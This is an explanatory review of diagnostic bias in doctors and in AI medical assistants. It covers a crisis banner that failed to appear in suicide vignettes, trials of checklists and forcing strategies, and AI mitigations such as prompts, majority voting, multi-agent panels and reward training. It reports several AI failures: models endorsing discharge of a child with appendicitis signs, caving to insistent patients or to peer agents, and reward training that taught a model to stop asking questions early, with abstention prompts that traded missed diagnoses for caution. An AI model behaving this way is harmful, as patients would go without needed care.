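ChatGPT Health can show a "Help is available" banner linking to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, a US service. Alongside their triage test, Ramaswamy and colleagues checked when the banner appeared in seven scenarios of suicidal thoughts. They again used two versions of each scenario, making 14 vignettes, and tested 16 variants of each vignette.

The banner appeared in only four of the 14 vignettes, and more often when the person described no specific method. It appeared in one of the six vignettes with active suicidal thoughts and an identified method, and in three of the other eight. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the senior author Girish Nadkarni calls the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk", because someone who says how they would harm themselves is usually in more danger. The numbers are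 too small to establish a general inversion, but they show that the banner failed to appear in cases where it should have.

A comparison within one scenario gives stronger evidence. When a 27-year-old man who had thought of a suicide method reported only his symptoms, all 16 responses included the banner. When his message also included normal blood test results, none of 16 responses did, although normal results do not make suicidal thoughts less dangerous.

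ChatGPT Health's advice did not change: in all 32 responses, it told him to see a doctor within 24–48 hours, one of the two levels of urgency the physicians accepted. The banner's failure to appear looks like anchoring on a reassuring finding, but the banner belongs to the platform and may depend on separate software, in which case the model's reasoning would not explain the failure. Ramaswamy and colleagues read the explanations that users see, not a full reasoning trace.

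### Where the evidence is thinner than for diagnosis

Much of the favourable evidence on counselling comes from single replies. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), therapists rated written answers from ChatGPT and Gemini above those of human therapists, though the study had only 23 therapist responses. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), three experts with psychiatric training rated replies from nine models and one human across 1,000 conversations, on qualities such as informativeness, safety and understanding. Neither study shows whether a model would explore a problem before advising. A CounselBench prompt, reproduced in *CARE-MH* (2026), instructs the model to assume "no further interaction", so asking the client a question would serve no purpose.

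The standard tests include few conversations about a crisis. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) found that 109 queries in health AI benchmarks, less than 0.7% of the total, involved self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Only 14 of the 109 were in conversational benchmarks. Studies with real patients are also scarce. Two of the 29 screening and diagnosis studies in the review *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* were prospective, meaning they followed patients forward instead of using old records or invented cases.

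The correct answer is also less certain in mental health cases. The clinicians who rated the urgency of all 112 psychiatric cases for Weilnhammer and colleagues agreed with a kappa of 0.50, while the three physicians who set the triage levels for ChatGPT Health reached 0.90. Unlike the psychiatric raters, the three physicians had guidelines compiled for each case, but psychiatry often has no guideline that would settle a case so clearly. A model that disagrees with one clinician may therefore agree with another.

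Unlike *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, which covered blood cancer, none of these counselling and psychiatric studies labelled reasoning traces for anchoring or premature closure by name. They did not test for diagnostic overshadowing either, and Sun and colleagues' benchmark could not have revealed it because they excluded every patient with more than one condition. A simple, direct test would be to describe the same chest pain to a model twice, with and without a psychiatric diagnosis in the record, and check whether it asks about the heart both times.

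## Forcing strategies and checklists tested on clinicians

Psychiatry's published diagnostic criteria have long served as a kind of checklist against hasty diagnosis. In *Operational criteria application does not change clinicians' opinion on the diagnosis*, clinicians gave a diagnosis first and then applied the criteria, which did not significantly change their opinions. Most of the first diagnoses may have been right, as the paper suggests, or people who check their own conclusions may tend to approve them. Trials elsewhere in medicine mostly use invented cases with known answers, so they can show whether a second look corrects errors.

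### What each intervention asks of a doctor

Most of these interventions draw on dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, intuitive mode and a slow, analytic one. Experienced doctors rely heavily on the fast mode, which works well when a case is what it seems to be. Pat Croskerry, a Canadian professor of emergency medicine, proposed the original cognitive forcing strategies, which are set rules that make doctors slow down. Doctors would be taught to recognise situations in which the fast mode tends to fail and to respond with one of these rules.

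The idea of forcing comes from machine design. Ely, Graber and Croskerry (2011), in *Checklists to Reduce Diagnostic Errors*, give the example of a cash machine that releases the money only after the customer has removed the card, so that nobody can leave the card behind. The table shows what the doctor who sees the breathless man would have to do under each of the main interventions.

| Intervention | What the doctor does |
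|---|---|
| Teaching about named biases | Learns beforehand that a triage note can anchor her |
| Cognitive forcing strategy | Follows a rule, such as looking for a second cause after finding the first |
| General checklist | Pauses to ask what else this could be, and what the worst case is |
| Complaint-specific checklist | Reads through a list of causes of breathlessness, which includes embolism |
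| Structured reflection | Writes down the findings for and against heart failure, then does the same for embolism |

Ely and colleagues wrote a checklist for each of 46 common complaints and describe one success. A 90-year-old woman with chronic lung disease was still breathless after two treatments for wheezing. Her doctors went through the breathlessness checklist and ordered a D-dimer test, and a scan then showed clots in her lungs. Ely and colleagues add that many other uses of the checklists changed nothing, and many led to further tests with negative results.

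### Teaching and warnings

In *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (2014), Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues gave 145 final-year medical students a 90-minute seminar on Croskerry's strategies. Another 46 students had that time for private study instead. The seminar covered search satisficing and availability bias, which is favouring a diagnosis because it comes easily to mind. More than three weeks later, the students diagnosed six test cases, each with an X-ray or a heart tracing.

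| Type of case | What the students did | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two conditions present | Looked for a second | 52% | 48% |
| One condition present | Named a second anyway | 64% | 77% |
| Uncommon condition that resembles a common one | Identified it | 45% | 45% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. As the middle row shows, students in both groups were at least as likely to report a second condition when there was none as when there was one. This suggests that the training failed because students, though willing to keep looking, could not read the images well enough to tell whether a second condition was present.

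The trial could have missed a modest benefit because it had only enough students to detect a difference of about 20 percentage points. Sherbino and colleagues also did not randomise the students. They gave the seminar to the first eight groups on the emergency rotation and not to the next three.

O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) found no clear benefit from a reminder given at the moment of decision, though such a reminder might work better than a seminar weeks earlier. In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, they randomised students and doctors to solve ten bias-inducing vignettes with or without the mnemonic SLOW, which prompts doctors to consider whether they are sure, what is lacking, whether the opposite could be true and what the worst case would be. The SLOW group averaged 2.8 correct answers and the control group 3.1 (95% confidence interval for the difference, −0.94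 to 0.45).

Only 76 of the 300 people recruited gave usable answers, fewer than half of the 168 the researchers had planned for. The SLOW group had to complete an on-screen checklist after each case but took only about two minutes longer over the whole test, which was not a significant difference. O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether people simply clicked through the checklist. If so, the tool did not work like the cash machine, because the software let users continue whether or not they had thought again.

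In separate interviews, doctors who used SLOW while thinking aloud liked it and felt it made them more careful. Some made safer plans without improving their diagnoses, a change the trial's score would not have measured. But the interviews did not measure benefit objectively, and the trial shows that doctors' approval of a tool may be a poor guide to its effect on accuracy.

Lambe, O'Reilly and colleagues (2016) reviewed 28 studies in *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning* and found a similar gap between what people learn and what they do. Some courses improved scores on tests of knowledge about biases, but the three studies that measured diagnostic accuracy, the use of mental shortcuts or the ability to spot errors found no significant effect. In another study, asking doctors to reconsider the case with the misleading detail removed helped them, but warning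 them about misleading details did not.

That second instruction is harder to use in practice, because somebody has to know which detail is misleading. A doctor could still try it on the detail she most suspects, by asking what she would think of the breathless man if the triage nurse had written only "short of breath".

*Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a successful randomised trial of bias training, by Jenkins, on the diagnosis of bipolar disorder in children. Mental health professionals who had learned about cognitive errors and ways to counter them made fewer diagnostic errors on vignettes. The vignettes tested for specific errors, so the result may not extend to cases where a clinician does not know which error to expect.

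### Lists of possible diagnoses

A complaint-specific checklist lists possible diagnoses, while a general prompt such as "what else could this be?" leaves the doctor to think of them. Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues compared the two in 90 medical students in Berlin (*Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, 2021). Each student diagnosed six simulated patients with shortness of breath and could choose from 30 examinations and tests.

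The control group gave only a final diagnosis. A second group had to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered. The remaining students did the same with the help of a printed list of 17 diagnoses. The list contained the correct diagnosis for only half of their cases, and the students knew that it might be missing.

| Help given | Correct diagnosis on student's own list | Final diagnosis correct | Share of listed correct diagnoses chosen |
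|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not recorded | 49% | – |
| Prompt to list alternatives | 69% | 53% | 77% |
| Prompt and a list with the correct diagnosis | 89% | 75% | 84% |
| Prompt and a list without it | 66% | 43% | 65% |

The last column is the third column divided by the second, which assumes that everyone who chose the correct diagnosis had written it down. Only the list that contained the correct diagnosis significantly improved accuracy compared with the control group.

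With the prompt alone, the correct diagnosis never occurred to students in 31% of cases. In another 16%, they wrote it down but chose something else. A reminder to think of alternatives can't help much in the first group of cases if nothing more comes to mind. The printed list gave only the names of diseases, yet it raised accuracy by more than 20 points. Many students must have known enough to recognise the correct disease once they saw its name, although a short list also makes a lucky guess easier.

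A list doesn't have to be complete to be useful on average. If it contains the correct diagnosis in a share *c* of cases, the expected accuracy is:

0.75*c* + 0.43(1 − *c*)

This exceeds the control group's 49% when *c* is above about 0.19. Ely and colleagues aimed for lists that would cover at least 99% of patients with a given complaint, so the average patient should gain. Any loss would fall on the few patients whose disease is missing from the list.

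Some other comparisons also favour specific content. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) lists a study by Shimizu and colleagues in which medical students diagnosed more accurately with a differential diagnosis checklist than by intuition, especially in difficult cases. A general debiasing checklist had no significant effect. But when Sibbald and colleagues compared a debiasing checklist with a specific one for reading heart tracings, neither significantly helped residents and cardiology fellows.

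*Checklists to reduce diagnostic error* (Al-Khafaji, Townshend and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 25 diagnostic checklists. Researchers had tested 14 of them for an effect on diagnosis, and seven of those improved it. Checklists that told doctors to do something, such as take a history or measure an interval on a heart tracing, reduced errors in five of seven studies. Checklists that addressed the doctor's thinking reduced errors in four of ten. These categories overlap, and the numbers are small.

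Study design made at least as much difference. Four of the five before-and-after studies found an improvement, compared with two of the six randomised trials. In a before-and-after study, the same person often looks at the same case twice, and a second look may catch errors with or without a checklist. One of the successful randomised trials allowed for this, and found that doctors corrected 27% of their errors in reading heart tracings with a checklist and 4% without one.

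### When a prompt can help

A prompt helps only if the doctor can still act on it. In another trial in AHRQ's list, a checklist for examining the heart raised residents' accuracy from 46% to 51%, but only if they could get more information while using it. If the breathless man's doctor reads the checklist's embolism prompt after he has gone home, she can no longer examine his legs.

The doctor also needs enough knowledge to use the prompt. *Effects of Use of Primary Care Checklists* tested whether a short checklist helped primary care paediatricians spot signs of sudden-death risk on children's heart tracings. It did not significantly improve detection or referral, and the paper suggests that a checklist may not be enough when the doctor lacks expertise in the field. However, AHRQ reports that checklists have helped novices more than experts in some studies, and tend to help more in complex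 cases than in simple ones.

A plausible but unproven explanation for these findings is that a list of diagnoses mainly helps people who would recognise the right diagnosis but might not think of it. An expert with a simple case has already thought of it, and a novice who cannot read the tracing would not recognise it. Kämmer's students were in between. However, *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022), a meta-analysis of 29 studies, found no significant differences between subgroups in how well such tools worked.

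That meta-analysis covers several kinds of reasoning tool, including checklists. It found a small average benefit of 0.20 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average clinician with a tool would do better than about 58% of clinicians without one.

### Findings for and against

Structured reflection has a better record. All five studies of structured reflection that Lambe and colleagues reviewed found some benefit, although one found a benefit only in complex cases. *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making*, a review of 44 studies with 4,380 medical professionals, calculated an effect size of 0.38 for guided reflection (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.52).

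These comparisons may overstate the benefit of reflection. Some control groups in Lambe and colleagues' review were told to diagnose quickly from first impressions, so part of the difference could be because hurrying made them less accurate. Reflection also takes longer, and the review could not separate the effect of the structure from the effect of the extra time. The same two researchers contributed to four of the five studies. *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias* describes an experiment with dengue fever cases in which reflection did not always correct residents' availability bias.

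Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, used reflection differently, to build up doctors' knowledge before they needed it. They randomised 91 residents in Brazil to practise on diseases that cause either jaundice or chronic diarrhoea. In a two-hour exercise, the residents listed the findings for and against several diagnoses for each case, noted what was missing, picked out the findings that distinguished look-alike diseases, and then compared their tables with those of experts.

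A week later, the residents read a case of either viral hepatitis or inflammatory bowel disease, supposedly for a different study. They then diagnosed six new cases. Three of the cases looked like the disease they had just read about, but none of the patients had it. The table regroups the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, by the diseases each resident had practised on.

| Practice a week earlier | No similar case just before | Similar case just before |
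|---|---|---|
| On these diseases | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| On the other diseases | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Reading a misleadingly similar case beforehand lowered the scores of residents who had not practised on that group of diseases, but hardly affected those who had. All the residents had done the same exercise and only the diseases differed, so the protection must have come from what they had learned about those particular diseases, not from a general habit of reflection. Without a misleading case beforehand, practice made no significant difference, and even the best group scored only 0.41.

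### Biased reasoning or missing knowledge

These trials are central to a dispute about why doctors make diagnostic errors. On one side, Croskerry and others argue that many errors come from biased reasoning by doctors who know enough to avoid them. Amoretti and Lalumera likewise say that errors from bias typically come from misapplied knowledge, not from a lack of it. If that is right, a prompt that interrupts a doctor's reasoning should reduce errors without teaching any medicine.

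*Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, by Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues, emphasises that knowledge is central to diagnostic expertise. On this view, warning a doctor about anchoring achieves little if she doesn't know which findings distinguish heart failure from embolism. Al Essa and colleagues interpreted their experiment on distracting findings in a similar way.

Reviews of real errors seem to favour the bias account. Lambe and colleagues cite estimates that faulty thinking contributes to about three-quarters of diagnostic errors, and internal medicine data in which the usual fault was poor synthesis of information rather than lack of knowledge. But the reviewers know how each case ended, which exposes them to the hindsight bias that Zwaan and colleagues found.

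The failures of the seminar and the mnemonic only partly support the knowledge account, because neither trial tested whether teaching medicine would have worked better. In addition, the participants in the seminar trial were students, and Sherbino and colleagues point out that novices may already reason slowly and analytically, which would leave a forcing strategy little fast thinking to interrupt. They suggest that experts might benefit more, citing research by Eva and colleagues in which experienced physicians were prone to giving early findings too much weight. Those results are some evidence against the view that knowledge protects against bias.

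The Brazilian experiment partly supports both sides, because bias and lack of knowledge combined to cause the residents' errors. Reading an irrelevant case changed their diagnoses without removing any of their knowledge, so the bias was real. But better knowledge of the diseases prevented it, and the misleading case did most harm to residents who had not practised telling the diseases apart.

Reflection at the time of diagnosis can improve accuracy without adding any facts, which is a problem for the strictest version of the knowledge account, as is the printed list of names in Berlin. Both suggest that doctors and students often fail to retrieve relevant knowledge they have. A prompt may be enough to help them retrieve it, but someone who lacks the knowledge needs teaching or a colleague. According to *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions*, a 2012 review of 41 studies by Graber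 and colleagues identified increasing knowledge, improving reasoning, and getting help from people or tools as promising approaches.

Some people who accept the bias account also doubt that training works. Norman quotes Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist whose work made cognitive biases famous, as writing that "little can be achieved without a considerable investment of effort".

### Extra time, tests and confidence

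Kämmer's students took about three minutes per case without a list, nearly four with a list that contained the correct diagnosis, and four minutes and 20 seconds with one that did not. Students with a list ordered no more tests than the control group. But the control group ordered 24 of the 30 available tests, at no cost and with no patient waiting, so there was little room for an increase. AHRQ warns that checklists can lead to more laboratory tests and scans in practice.

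Confidence rose by about ten points on a scale from 10 to 100, whether or not the correct diagnosis was on the list. Students with an incomplete list were therefore more confident than the control group but no more accurate. They also seem to have abandoned correct ideas. They wrote down the correct diagnosis almost as often as students who had only the prompt, but when they had written it down, they chose it less often (65% against 77%). Kämmer and colleagues did not test that difference for significance. Looking further also carried a risk in the seminar trial, where each false second diagnosis could have led to treatment for a condition the patient didn't have.

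Most of these trials took place outside clinics, and doctors can ignore a prompt when they are busy. In *Implementation of diagnostic pauses in the ambulatory setting*, a pilot study, clinicians received 135 alerts asking them to pause and reconsider a diagnosis. They responded to 82, and 13% of the alerts led to new actions. The clinicians found the pauses brief but would have preferred them in real time and for patients at higher risk of error. AHRQ lists one trial of a differential diagnosis checklist with primary care doctors in a clinical setting, which found no significant difference from usual care.

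### Predictions for a machine with wide knowledge

A language model's training covers far more diseases than a medical student's does. If missing knowledge causes most errors, a model should be hard to mislead about diseases its training covered well, and a debiasing prompt should add little. Its remaining errors should mostly involve similar diseases that it can name but not tell apart. Giving it the findings that distinguish those diseases should help more than warning it about anchoring.

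The bias account predicts that a model can anchor even on a case it would otherwise get right, so interrupting its reasoning should help even if the interruption adds no medical facts. If the model instead fails to retrieve knowledge it has, asking "what else could this be?" should help it more than it helped the students in Berlin, because the model has more knowledge to retrieve. But the question would not help a model that already lists embolism and still chooses heart failure.

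A tester can separate these possibilities by giving the model the breathless man's case with and without the triage note. If the model names embolism only without the note, it has the necessary knowledge, and the note interfered with its use. The note must carry no real information about the risk of embolism, or Norman's objection about sound updating would apply. If the model misses embolism both times, the tester can add the name of the disease, and then the findings that distinguish it from heart failure, to see which the model needed.

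Each account fits some of the earlier results. GPT-4 could identify embolism as a possible cause of coughing up blood, but it often left embolism out when the same vignette opened with the patient's lung disease. However, insistent patients misled the least knowledgeable models most, as the knowledge account would predict.

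## Forcing steps and checklists built into AI systems

Software can stop a model from starting a step until it has finished the previous one, whereas a busy doctor can click past a checklist. Few of the remedies researchers have tried do this. The mildest add a sentence or two to the model's instructions, while others run the model many times, divide the work between several models, or retrain the model.

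### Warnings, rules and examples

Handler and colleagues added a safety prompt to their multiple-choice questions, instructing models to abstain unless they were "highly confident" that one option was clearly correct. On average, the prompt reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from about 70% to 48%. Grok 3 improved most, from 75% to 29% on MedQA, but it also got fewer of the answerable questions right. For the other four models, the share of unanswerable questions answered fell by about 18 percentage points, while accuracy on the answerable ones fell by only 1 point.

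Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often a question has no good answer. If the share is *u*, and a wrong answer is as bad as a lost right one, the prompt helps when:

0.18*u* > 0.01(1 − *u*), or *u* > 5%

In this test *u* was 50%, so the prompt was bound to look good. On an ordinary examination it would probably do slight harm.

The prompt for open-ended questions was weaker. It told models to recommend immediate care if the situation might be urgent, and to express uncertainty if they lacked information, but not to ask for that information. Premature closure fell by 4 to 8 points on the ordinary questions and by 9 to 20 on the adversarial ones, where all five models still failed more than half the time. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed sending home the child with signs of appendicitis under both prompts.

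The trade-off can be much worse when missing information is harder to recognise. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 1,048 notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital. Even when told to abstain if the evidence was insufficient, most models diagnosed more than 60% of the patients whose notes psychiatrists had judged inadequate. When the notes arrived section by section, instructions to ask or abstain reduced premature diagnoses but increased missed diagnoses. A model can detect a missing answer option by checking each option in turn, but deciding whether a psychiatric note is sufficient takes judgement. The two psychiatrists who read every note agreed only moderately on which were sufficient (kappa 0.59).

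Showing a model examples of biased answers may protect against misleading suggestions better than warning it about bias. *LLM Reasoning Does Not Protect Against Clinical Cognitive Biases* compared a prompt containing such examples with an instruction to counteract bias. The instruction multiplied the odds of a biased answer by 0.6 in both model families, while the examples multiplied them by 0.1 for Llama and 0.25 for Qwen3. If 30% of a model's answers were biased at first, the instruction would reduce that to about 20%, and the examples would reduce it to about 4% for Llama or 10% for Qwen3.

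Zuo and colleagues had less success with the patient who insists on a wrong diagnosis. They tried three instructions on their six models.

| Instruction | Change in accuracy, in points | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Look for bias in what the patient says | −2.5 to +7.8 | 4 of 6 |
| Consider all relevant medical aspects | +2.5 to +5.5 | 6 of 6 |
| Separate objective facts from opinions first | −7.0 to +2.5 | 2 of 6 |

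Only the second instruction helped consistently. It recovered about half of what GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro had lost, but less than 5 of the 39 points ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo had lost. Zuo and colleagues also lowered the temperature, which reduces randomness in a model's choice of words. This didn't protect any model reliably, and Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B lost a further 13.3 points. Once the patient has made the wrong answer the most probable one, less randomness makes the model choose it more often.

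These results are compatible because the models faced different tasks. In Handler and colleagues' multiple-choice test, a model could avoid the error by declining to answer, so a stricter rule was enough. BiasMedQA adds its misleading material as a short, recognisable passage, and the examples show the model what such a passage looks like. The model may learn to disregard these passages, which would be a problem in a hospital, where suggestions are often right. The patient in Zuo and colleagues' study mixed the wrong belief with real symptoms, so there was no separate passage to disregard. The model also had no way to abstain.

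A model warned about bias must also work out which statement is biased, but it can follow an instruction to consider everything without knowing that. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) reached a similar conclusion using general questions. Telling models to ignore the anchor or reflect on their answers was not enough, and they needed information from several angles.

### Stated doubt and repeated runs

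Lopez and colleagues told models how far to trust a clinician's notes. They added a statement of doubt to the notes, beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning", told the model that the clinician was inexperienced, or did both. Misleading notes had lowered GPT-5's score by 10.4 points when it ran without reasoning, and all three approaches recovered the loss. They also worked for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all three models kept the benefit of the expert's notes. But GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash hardly improved at ranking the correct diagnosis first.

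Stating doubt improves the model's information more than its reasoning, since an unsure colleague's list deserves less weight. The test also favoured this approach, because the misleading notes left out the correct diagnosis and recommended poor next steps, so trusting them less was unlikely to make the model's answers worse. Notes that argued for a wrong diagnosis would be a harder test. Clinicians also have to know that they are unsure before they can say so, and the nurse who typed "SOB/CHF" for the breathless man probably had no doubts.

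The same prompts cut the share of moderately harmful steps that models copied in more than half of the runs from 24.2% to 1.2%. They were less reliable for the most dangerous steps. Of the 27 steps that could have killed the patient, GPT-5 repeated 11 at least once without any of the prompts, and between 10 and 14 with one of them.

A hospital could instead run the model 20 times on each case and keep only the steps that appear in more than half of the runs. Averaged over all 21 settings, this cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%, and in ten settings it removed them all.

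The comparison overstates the filter's benefit, because the 32.1% includes steps that appeared only once in 20 runs, and a doctor normally reads one answer. A step with a 10% chance of appearing in any one answer has an 88% chance of appearing at least once in 20 independent runs, but the filter would almost certainly remove it. A step that appears 80% of the time would get through more than 99% of the time. Although a majority vote removes occasional errors, it therefore makes frequent errors more likely to appear, including those of a model that reliably anchors on a note. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B still repeated about 30% of the potentially fatal steps after filtering.

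The filter also removed 20.5% of the helpful steps in the expert's notes and kept 73.1%. The loss could be larger for ideas that a model has to generate unaided, since models tend to copy steps they have just read. If only three runs in 20 suggest the D-dimer test that the breathless man most needs, a majority vote deletes it. One alternative would be to require a majority for treatments but flag a dangerous diagnosis if even one run mentions it. That would produce more false alarms and still require 20 runs per patient.

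### A second model for the diagnosis

Zuo and colleagues also separated the interview from the diagnosis. Each of the six models interviewed the insistent patient, and then o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, read the transcript and chose the answer. Accuracy rose by 10 to 39 points for five of the interviewers and fell by 1 point for GPT-4o.

They calculate that this recovered about 90% to 140% of the accuracy that the five had lost to the patient's bias. Recovery can exceed 100% because o1-mini is better at diagnosis than most of the interviewers, so accuracy rose with the standard patient too. The remaining effect of the bias is the difference in accuracy between the standard and the insistent patient when o1-mini makes the diagnosis.

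| Interviewer | Points lost when the interviewer diagnoses | Points lost when o1-mini diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19.5 | 11.2 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 22.0 | 10.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo | 39.0 | 14.8 |

The second model roughly halved the loss for the weaker interviewers but increased it for GPT-4o. When o1-mini also conducted the interview, it lost only 2.1 points and was right 85.1% of the time, compared with 64% to 76% when it worked from the other models' transcripts. Much of the loss therefore came from the transcripts. They included the interviewer's replies, so if the interviewer had accepted the patient's theory, o1-mini saw both of them supporting it. Passing on only the patient's statements might help, though the patient's one-sided emphasis would remain. Zuo and colleagues prefer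 two models to o1-mini alone because o1-mini costs more to run and its developer did not optimise it for conversation.

### Panels and devil's advocates

In a panel, several copies of a model take different roles and discuss the case. Ke, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations*, had GPT-4 Turbo play a junior doctor who makes the diagnosis, a devil's advocate, a senior doctor who points out biases, and a recorder. They used 16 cases in which bias had misled real doctors. In one, doctors attributed an older woman's breathlessness to heart failure, but she had tuberculosis that had spread through her body. She was taking infliximab, a drug that weakens the body's defences against tuberculosis.

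Ke and colleagues tested a panel of GPT-4 agents, acting as doctors, on 16 cases. The first diagnosis was wrong in all 80 runs. After the discussion, one of the panel's top two diagnoses was correct in 61 runs (76%). But the researchers had instructed the junior doctor to make swift assumptions, and they counted one diagnosis before the discussion and two after it. They compared the panel with human doctors, not with a single GPT-4 asked to reconsider. Panels without the senior doctor scored 64%, and panels with a specialist in that role scored 69%. With only 16 cases, the differences between panels are too small to show that discussing bias helped.

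Microsoft's system gives the challenger a more specific job. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), one model plays five doctors who question a simulated patient and order tests. "Dr. Challenger" looks for anchoring, points out contradictory evidence and proposes tests that could disprove the leading diagnosis. "Dr. Checklist" mainly checks that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent. On 304 difficult published cases, using the panel with OpenAI's o3 cut the average cost of tests from $7,850 to $4,735 and raised accuracy from 78.6% to 81.9%, though the gain in accuracy was not significant. Accuracy improved significantly for most of the weaker models.

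Nori and colleagues read some of the cases in which the panel and o3 alone disagreed. In one, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 fixed on antibiotic toxicity and ordered a brain scan, while the panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests. The idea came from "Dr. Hypothesis", who keeps the list of possible diagnoses, rather than from the challenger. The accuracy figures compare the whole panel with a model that had only brief instructions, so they don't show how much the challenger contributed. None of the patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so the test could not measure how often continued searching leads the panel to find problems that don't exist.

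Agents in a panel also conform to one another. Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, recorded the votes of three agents before and after they read a summary of one another's analyses. When two agents agreed on a wrong answer and the third had the right one, the third switched to the wrong answer in 59% to 72% of cases. Dissenters who were wrong switched only slightly more often, in 63% to 78% of cases. On MedQA, the discussion was 1 to 4 points less accurate than a vote among five independent answers from the same model, and it used at least 1.4 times as much text.

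Discussion also made unanimity less informative. On MedQA, a unanimous final answer was right 81% to 94% of the time when the agents had agreed from the start, but only 58% to 63% of the time when they had begun two against one. A doctor who saw only the final agreement could not tell which had happened. Nguyen and colleagues recommend recording the votes before any discussion and using those to decide which cases need a clinician. They tested three open models without extended reasoning, so stronger models may be less easily swayed.

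In *Agents Catching Agents*, Cajas Ordóñez, Munnangi and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong answer. When two peers asserted it, a Gemini 2.5 agent that had rejected it when working alone adopted it in 15 of 40 cases. A single peer giving an arbitrary wrong answer had no effect in 20 cases. A false flag from an automated screening system, which resembles a triage note, raised adoption by 22 to 26 percentage points. On 120 harder cases, warning the agent that its peers might be wrong reduced adoption from 64% to 37%, and telling it to review their answers critically reduced it to 12%. As with the insistent patient, giving the agent a task seems to work better than warning it, although an agent told to be critical may also reject peers who are right.

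### Rewards for asking, revising and abstaining

Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, which can teach a model to stop early. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) trained a small medical model on simulated patients, with a small penalty for each question. When rewarded only for its final decision, the model often learned to commit too soon, sometimes after a single question. Its average score rose because most patients were not in danger, but it failed on some of the few who were. Even a model that had first learned to gather information carefully began to skip questions and did worse on high-risk patients.

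Murphy and Saenz then added a reward for each question that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition. In the diagnostic task, this improved the results in all three training runs. Too much encouragement to explore, however, led to unnecessary requests. In one example of severe abdominal pain, the best possible strategy needed four findings, but a model trained to explore requested eight. The diagnostic test set contained only two high-risk patients, so the study is stronger evidence of how a reward can go wrong than of which reward is safe.

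Ordering a test helps little if the model misreads the result. *MedAction* (2026) therefore rewards the model for a test only if its leading diagnosis does not then move further from the truth. With this reward, 4.6% of tests were followed by a step in the wrong direction, compared with 15.2% when the model was rewarded for ordering the same tests as the reference case. This method comes closest to training against anchoring, but it requires cases where the true diagnosis is known.

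Two general, non-medical methods reward a model for recognising that a question lacks information. *Abstain-R1* (2026) gives partial credit for abstaining on an unanswerable question and full credit for also naming the missing information. On an answerable question, though, it deducts a mark for "I don't know" but nothing for a wrong answer. That discourages needless refusals in mathematics, but in medicine it would teach a model to guess whenever it thought an answer existed. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) ranks asking for the missing fact highest, followed by giving a conditional answer ("if his calf is swollen, he needs a scan") and then abstaining. It penalises unsupported assumptions, such as GPT-OSS 20B's assumption that an unrequested gene test was negative.

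### A checklist for the breathless man

The following illustrative prompt combines several of these ideas, but nobody has tested it as a whole. The assistant first receives the man's age, history of heart failure and complaint. The software holds back the triage note until the assistant has completed the first three steps.

1. List the conditions that could explain the symptom, including the most dangerous.
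2. For the leading diagnosis and the most dangerous alternative, write down the findings for, the findings against and what is missing.
3. Ask for the missing fact most likely to change the plan. Revise the list when you have the answer.
4. Read the triage note. If it changes the order of your list, name the medical fact responsible.
5. Choose one: recommend a plan, ask another question, or escalate. Do not recommend sending the patient home while a dangerous cause is still likely enough to need a test. Do not escalate merely because the case is difficult.

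The last sentence adapts an instruction that Fang and colleagues used in *ROUNDS* to discourage needless abstention.

| Step | What it can catch | What it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The note keeps embolism off the list | His history of heart failure has the same effect |
| 2 | The model attributes one swollen calf to fluid retention | The model counts the calf against heart failure, but by too little |
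| 3 | Nobody has looked at his legs | The model doesn't know that legs matter, or the answer it gets is wrong |
| 4 | The model moves heart failure up because the nurse wrote it | The note changes the order, and the model gives another reason |
| 5 | The model sends him home with an 11% chance of a clot | The model wrongly puts the chance at 1% |

Holding back the note matters more than the wording of step 4, because once the note is in the model's input, an instruction to disregard it is just another request to ignore an anchor. But the software can hold back only what someone has identified as a possible anchor, and it cannot sensibly remove the man's heart failure from his history.

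Steps 2 and 5 depend on medical knowledge that the prompt doesn't supply. A version for breathlessness could add that heart failure usually swells both legs and that testing for a clot is worthwhile when the chance of one is above about 1.8%. These additions would make the prompt more like the complaint-specific checklists that helped students in Berlin, but a hospital would need a separate version for each complaint.

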